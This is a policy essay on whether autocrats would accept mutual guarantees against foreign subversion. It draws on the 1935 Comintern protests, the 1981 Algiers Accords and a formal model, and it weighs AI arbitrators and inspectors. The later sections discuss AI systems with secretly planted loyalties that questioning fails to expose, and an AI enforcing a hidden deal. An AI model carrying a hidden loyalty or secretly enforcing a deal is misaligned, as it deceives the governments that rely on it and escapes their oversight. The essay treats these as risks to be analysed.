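The Comintern held a world congress in Moscow in the summer of 1935, where American communists gave speeches. On 25 August the American ambassador, William Bullitt, took a formal protest to Nikolai Krestinsky, the deputy foreign minister. According to Bullitt (1935), in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Bullitt) to the Secretary of State*, Krestinsky replied that if the note was about the congress, "I can tell you before reading it that it will be rejected."

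The Soviet government answered officially two days later. *Die Proteste der Vereinigten Staaten und anderer Mächte bei der Sowjetregierung* (1935), a German legal review of the dispute, quotes it as saying that it had accepted no obligations of any kind regarding the Comintern. Secretary of State Cordell Hull called the pledge's language "absolutely clear and in no way ambiguous", but he did so in a press statement because Washington didn't want to worsen relations by sending a second formal note.

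Other governments had the same experience. Britain, Italy, Latvia and Japan all complained about the congress, and each had its own agreement with Moscow against hostile propaganda. Britain had first complained of such propaganda in September 1921, about six months after signing a trade agreement that prohibited it. Litvinov replied that the Comintern was no more part of his government than the rival Second International, based in Brussels, was part of Belgium's. When Japan protested in 1935, Moscow complained in turn about Japanese support for anti-communist Russians in Manchuria.

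The pledge of 1933 failed because the United States had no penalty it was willing to use, even though the breach was visible and the pledge's wording was clear. Ending relations would have harmed the United States more than the speeches did, since American communists weren't close to taking power. A covert breach would have been even harder to punish. A modern pact would have a similar problem with nominally independent groups, because a government can deny responsibility for hackers, mercenaries or a private company, much as Moscow did with the Comintern.

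But this is only one pledge, and Roosevelt wasn't threatening Stalin's rule. Stalin might have restrained the Comintern if the Americans had been able to do him equal harm. The pledge may also have led Moscow to drop some operations it was considering, and dropped plans would leave little evidence.

### The American pledge of 1981

In January 1981 the United States pledged "not to intervene, directly or indirectly, politically or militarily, in Iran's internal affairs", to help end a crisis in which Iranians had held American hostages for more than a year. Algeria mediated, and the pledge appears in the declaration by the Government of Algeria (1981), part of what became known as the Algiers Accords. Iran made no matching promise in that clause. The rest of the deal concerned frozen Iranian assets and legal claims.

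On 19 January President Carter (1981), whose government made the promise, approved a set of accompanying undertakings and described them as legally binding on both countries once Iran had agreed to them. Ronald Reagan replaced him the next day. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Algeria* (1981) shows that by 22 January, Algeria was asking for clarification of remarks about the agreements, and reporters were asking whether the new administration would carry them out.

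The accords also set up a tribunal in The Hague where Iran could bring complaints. In August 1996, according to the United States' statement of defence, Iran claimed there that American economic sanctions and interference in its internal affairs had broken the agreement. Such a claim can establish that a state has broken its word, but the process is too slow to protect a ruler who fears assassination.

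In 2026 the United States joined the war that began with Khamenei's death. American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in 39 days, according to reports cited by International Arbitration, a law firm's website. The site explains that lawyers could still argue about whether bombing a country counts as intervening in its "internal affairs". But Trump also demanded a role in choosing Khamenei's successor, which is hard to describe as anything except intervention in those affairs.

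If Iran was relying on the American pledge, its main mistake was to give up its leverage at the start. Once it released the hostages on 20 January 1981, it had nothing comparable to withhold if the United States broke its promise. A durable guarantee would need each side to have something the other wanted every year and could be refused. Israel had signed nothing, so Khamenei would still have faced a very capable enemy even if the United States had complied fully.

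More than 45 years passed between the pledge and the killing of an Iranian supreme leader, but the pledge probably doesn't explain the delay. Attacking Iran was expensive and dangerous throughout that period, and Washington put heavy economic pressure on the regime despite the pledge.

### Rulers who gain from foreign threats

Some autocrats might be better off without a guarantee even if it worked. *Autocratic Stability in the Shadow of Foreign Threats* (Di Lonardo, Sun and Tyson, 2020) uses a formal model to argue that foreign threats make an autocrat more likely to keep power. In the model, the ruler first chooses how much domestic security to have. A domestic opposition then decides whether to challenge him, and a foreign power then decides whether to overthrow whoever is in charge.

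The foreign power intervenes only if it expects enough harm from leaving that government in place to justify intervening. Di Lonardo, Sun and Tyson's *Supplemental Materials* show that more domestic security reduces this harm in the model. For example, a ruler who spends more on policing his own country might have less money for making trouble abroad.

If the foreign power and the opposition want similar things, removing the ruler is attractive to the foreign power because someone friendly to it may replace him. To make himself not worth attacking, he may need more domestic security than he would otherwise have chosen, which also protects him from the opposition. If he already has enough, he doesn't reduce it, because he still faces the opposition. The foreign threat can therefore increase his safety from the opposition but can't reduce it.

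The ruler gains in a different way if the foreign power dislikes the opposition as much as it dislikes him. The opposition doesn't rebel, because it knows the foreign power would overthrow it if it won. The foreign power also has less reason to remove the ruler, because the hostile opposition might take over. He can therefore choose a level of security at which foreigners would leave him alone but would still remove his opponents if they took power. In the basic version of the model, he then keeps power with certainty.

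Bocconi University's *When superpower barks dictators bite* offers Syria as a possible example. Bashar al-Assad concentrated his attacks on rebels whom the West liked, and put less effort into fighting Islamic State. He may have bet that the United States wouldn't remove him if the extremists might replace him.

A ruler who signed a guarantee would give up this protection, so his domestic risk might rise by some amount *e*. The pact would then be worth signing only if *cf* > *v* + *s* + *e*. In the first example, the pact removed one percentage point of foreign risk. If inspections add 0.3 points, the loss of his own agents 0.4 and bolder domestic rivals another 0.4, his total risk rises from 3% to 3.1% and he should refuse.

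A ruler could also get some protection without a treaty. Di Lonardo and colleagues show that autocrats have an incentive to encourage hostility to foreign powers among influential people at home, so that those powers would rather keep the current ruler. Maduro failed to do this with his vice-president, whom Washington found it could work with.

There are limits to what the model can explain. If intervention might fail, some opponents whom the threat would otherwise have deterred will rebel. The model also assumes that everyone knows about the threat, and a secret operation can't deter people who haven't heard of it. In the model, the foreign power never has to intervene if all the players anticipate each other correctly. But the United States attacked two rulers within two months in 2026, so at least some of the real players misjudged the others or had motives that the model leaves out.

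This reason for refusing a pact would also weaken as a regime automated its security. A ruler whose machines can already stop any revolt has few domestic challengers for a foreign threat to frighten, and he already has the extra security that the threat would have pushed him to buy. The threat would benefit him much less but would still endanger him.

### A cautious ruler's reasons to sign

Average years in power may be the wrong measure for a ruler who expects prison or death when he falls. A ruler protected by AI might also be very unsure how likely a foreign power is to overthrow him. His systems could work perfectly for twenty years and then fail in an afternoon because a rival exploited a flaw it had always known about in the AI that commanded his forces.

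Suppose the ruler thinks there is a 90% chance that his systems are sound, in which case *f* is 0.1%, and a 10% chance that a rival knows of a flaw, in which case *f* is 5%. The other numbers are the same as in the first example. If the systems are sound, the pact would cut his expected rule from 91 years to 74. If they are flawed, the pact would raise it from 17 years to 26. Weighted by the probability of each case, his expected rule is about 83 years without the pact and 69 with it. He might still sign to protect himself against the worse case, as a homeowner buys fire insurance that costs more than it pays out on average.

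But a guarantee would also expose the ruler to new risks, because an inspector could find the flaw he is afraid of or plant a new one. Caution is a good reason to give up oil, trade or a chance to subvert somebody else in return for a guarantee, but a much weaker reason to let foreigners near the command system. A very cautious ruler could want protection and still refuse the guarantee because he thinks inspection is too dangerous.

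Some evidence suggests that autocrats will pay to keep each other in power. Cottiero and Schneider collected data on loans to 143 countries between 1967 and 2021 from 18 international lenders dominated by authoritarian governments. They found that these lenders support authoritarian governments that face acute threats to their survival. IFES, an organisation that works on elections, cites research suggesting that autocrats are less likely to cooperate in alliances against outside enemies, but often expect their allies' help against domestic ones.

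AI would make this kind of help less valuable. If an ally's promise of rescue removes a quarter of the domestic risk, it lowers that risk by 0.25 percentage points for a ruler whose *d* is 1%, but by only 0.025 points if AI has cut *d* to 0.1%. Autocrats' record of supporting each other is therefore weak evidence that they would agree on protection from other states, which is the protection an AI-secured ruler would need most.

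A government could also have a reason to promise restraint even if it didn't fear subversion itself. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, argue that the United States should reassure Beijing that it doesn't mean to destabilise its authority. They worry that Chinese leaders who saw American AI as a threat to their rule might neglect safety, speed up plans to invade Taiwan or even go to war.

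Brundage and Werner say the two countries would need to be able to verify each other's commitments, probably by tracking the use of computing power. That might work for a promise about training dangerous AI, but it would do much less for a promise about subversion, because a spy can recruit a general without using much computing power.

### Could AI make the promises binding?

AI might be able to enforce promises that rulers didn't trust each other to keep. In Forethought's report on lock-in, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that people or institutions with conflicting values could jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise, then give those systems enough power, including military power, to enforce it. A ruler who later wanted to break his word couldn't order the system to help him. The system could also outlast both rulers, so a new president in Washington or leader in Tehran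 wouldn't put the agreement in doubt.

Finnveden and his co-authors also explain why rulers might want mutual guarantees urgently. AGI could speed up technological progress and the social processes that lead to wars and shifts of power, so a ruler might see a lifetime's worth of upheaval in a few years. In the model, this would raise *f*, the yearly foreign risk. If *f* rose from 2% to 10% and nothing else changed, the first pact would extend expected rule from about 9 years to 16. The two rulers could begin with an arrangement meant to last a few decades and strengthen it later.

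A weaker version would only check promises. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* discusses how advanced AI systems might make believable commitments to one another. One option is an arbitrator, a much more capable AI that judges whether each party intends to do what it says. If several parties of similar ability build it together, each can be fairly confident that no other party has secretly biased it.

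Leskelä acknowledges that even a far more capable system might not be able to understand a complicated one from the inside. A party could secretly change something in its surroundings before it opened itself to inspection, and a party that was better than the others in some area could use that advantage to hide its intentions. Leskelä adds that the arbitrator might cost more to run than the agreements were worth.

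The condition about similar ability is a serious obstacle for rulers. A small autocracy that built an arbitrator with the United States would rely on a partner with better models and probably better engineers. Lamerton and Roger's experiment suggests that questioning the finished arbitrator wouldn't reliably expose a secret loyalty. Access to the training data would help, but the stronger partner would still know more about how to hide something in it. Beijing already distrusted the H20, so it would be very unlikely to entrust its internal security to a jointly built AI without extensive checking. Beijing would worry about an AI like the one in *AI 2027*, which enforced a secret deal as well as a treaty.

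The arbitrator would also need access to many government secrets. To find out whether the CIA was recruiting Chinese officials, it would have to see the CIA's files, China's surveillance data, or both. If somebody corrupted the arbitrator, both governments could lose their most important secrets at once, which would make *v* much larger than in the examples. The arbitrator could check only the records it was shown, so an agency that wanted to cheat could keep an operation on paper or give it to a contractor.

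The rulers would also have to decide what the AI should do when it finds a breach. If it can only report breaches, the rulers still have to decide on a punishment, and they may be as reluctant as Washington was in 1935. If it can punish breaches itself, it has to be strong enough to hurt both governments. Each ruler would then be back in the guardianship dilemma, having created a force that could remove him and that he had only helped to design.

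A ruler could use the same technology to commit himself to a threat, by setting his machines to retaliate against any state that removed him. He would need nobody else's agreement, and the machines could retaliate even if he was no longer around to do it himself. Leskelä notes that better ways to make commitments also make threats more practical. But the machines would have to identify who was responsible, possibly within hours and from evidence that a third state had forged. A mistake could start a war that neither government wanted.

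AI may be more useful for making inspections less dangerous. A human inspector can tell his government everything he has seen. An AI inspector could in principle search a rival's records, report only whether it had found a breach, and then be erased by the host government while both sides watched. It would need no control over either side's forces. If one side had corrupted it, it might give false answers, but it couldn't give a rival control of the regime as long as it could send out only a yes or a no.

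Suppose this cut *v* from 0.3% to 0.05%. The ruler whose foreign risk was 0.4% was better off refusing an inspected pact at the higher value. If *c* stayed at one half, he would now gain from a pact, and his expected rule would rise from about 71 years to 80. But if cheating outside the inspected records and attacks by third states reduced *c* to one tenth, the pact would remove only 0.04 percentage points of risk, which is less than *v*, and he would again be slightly better off without it.
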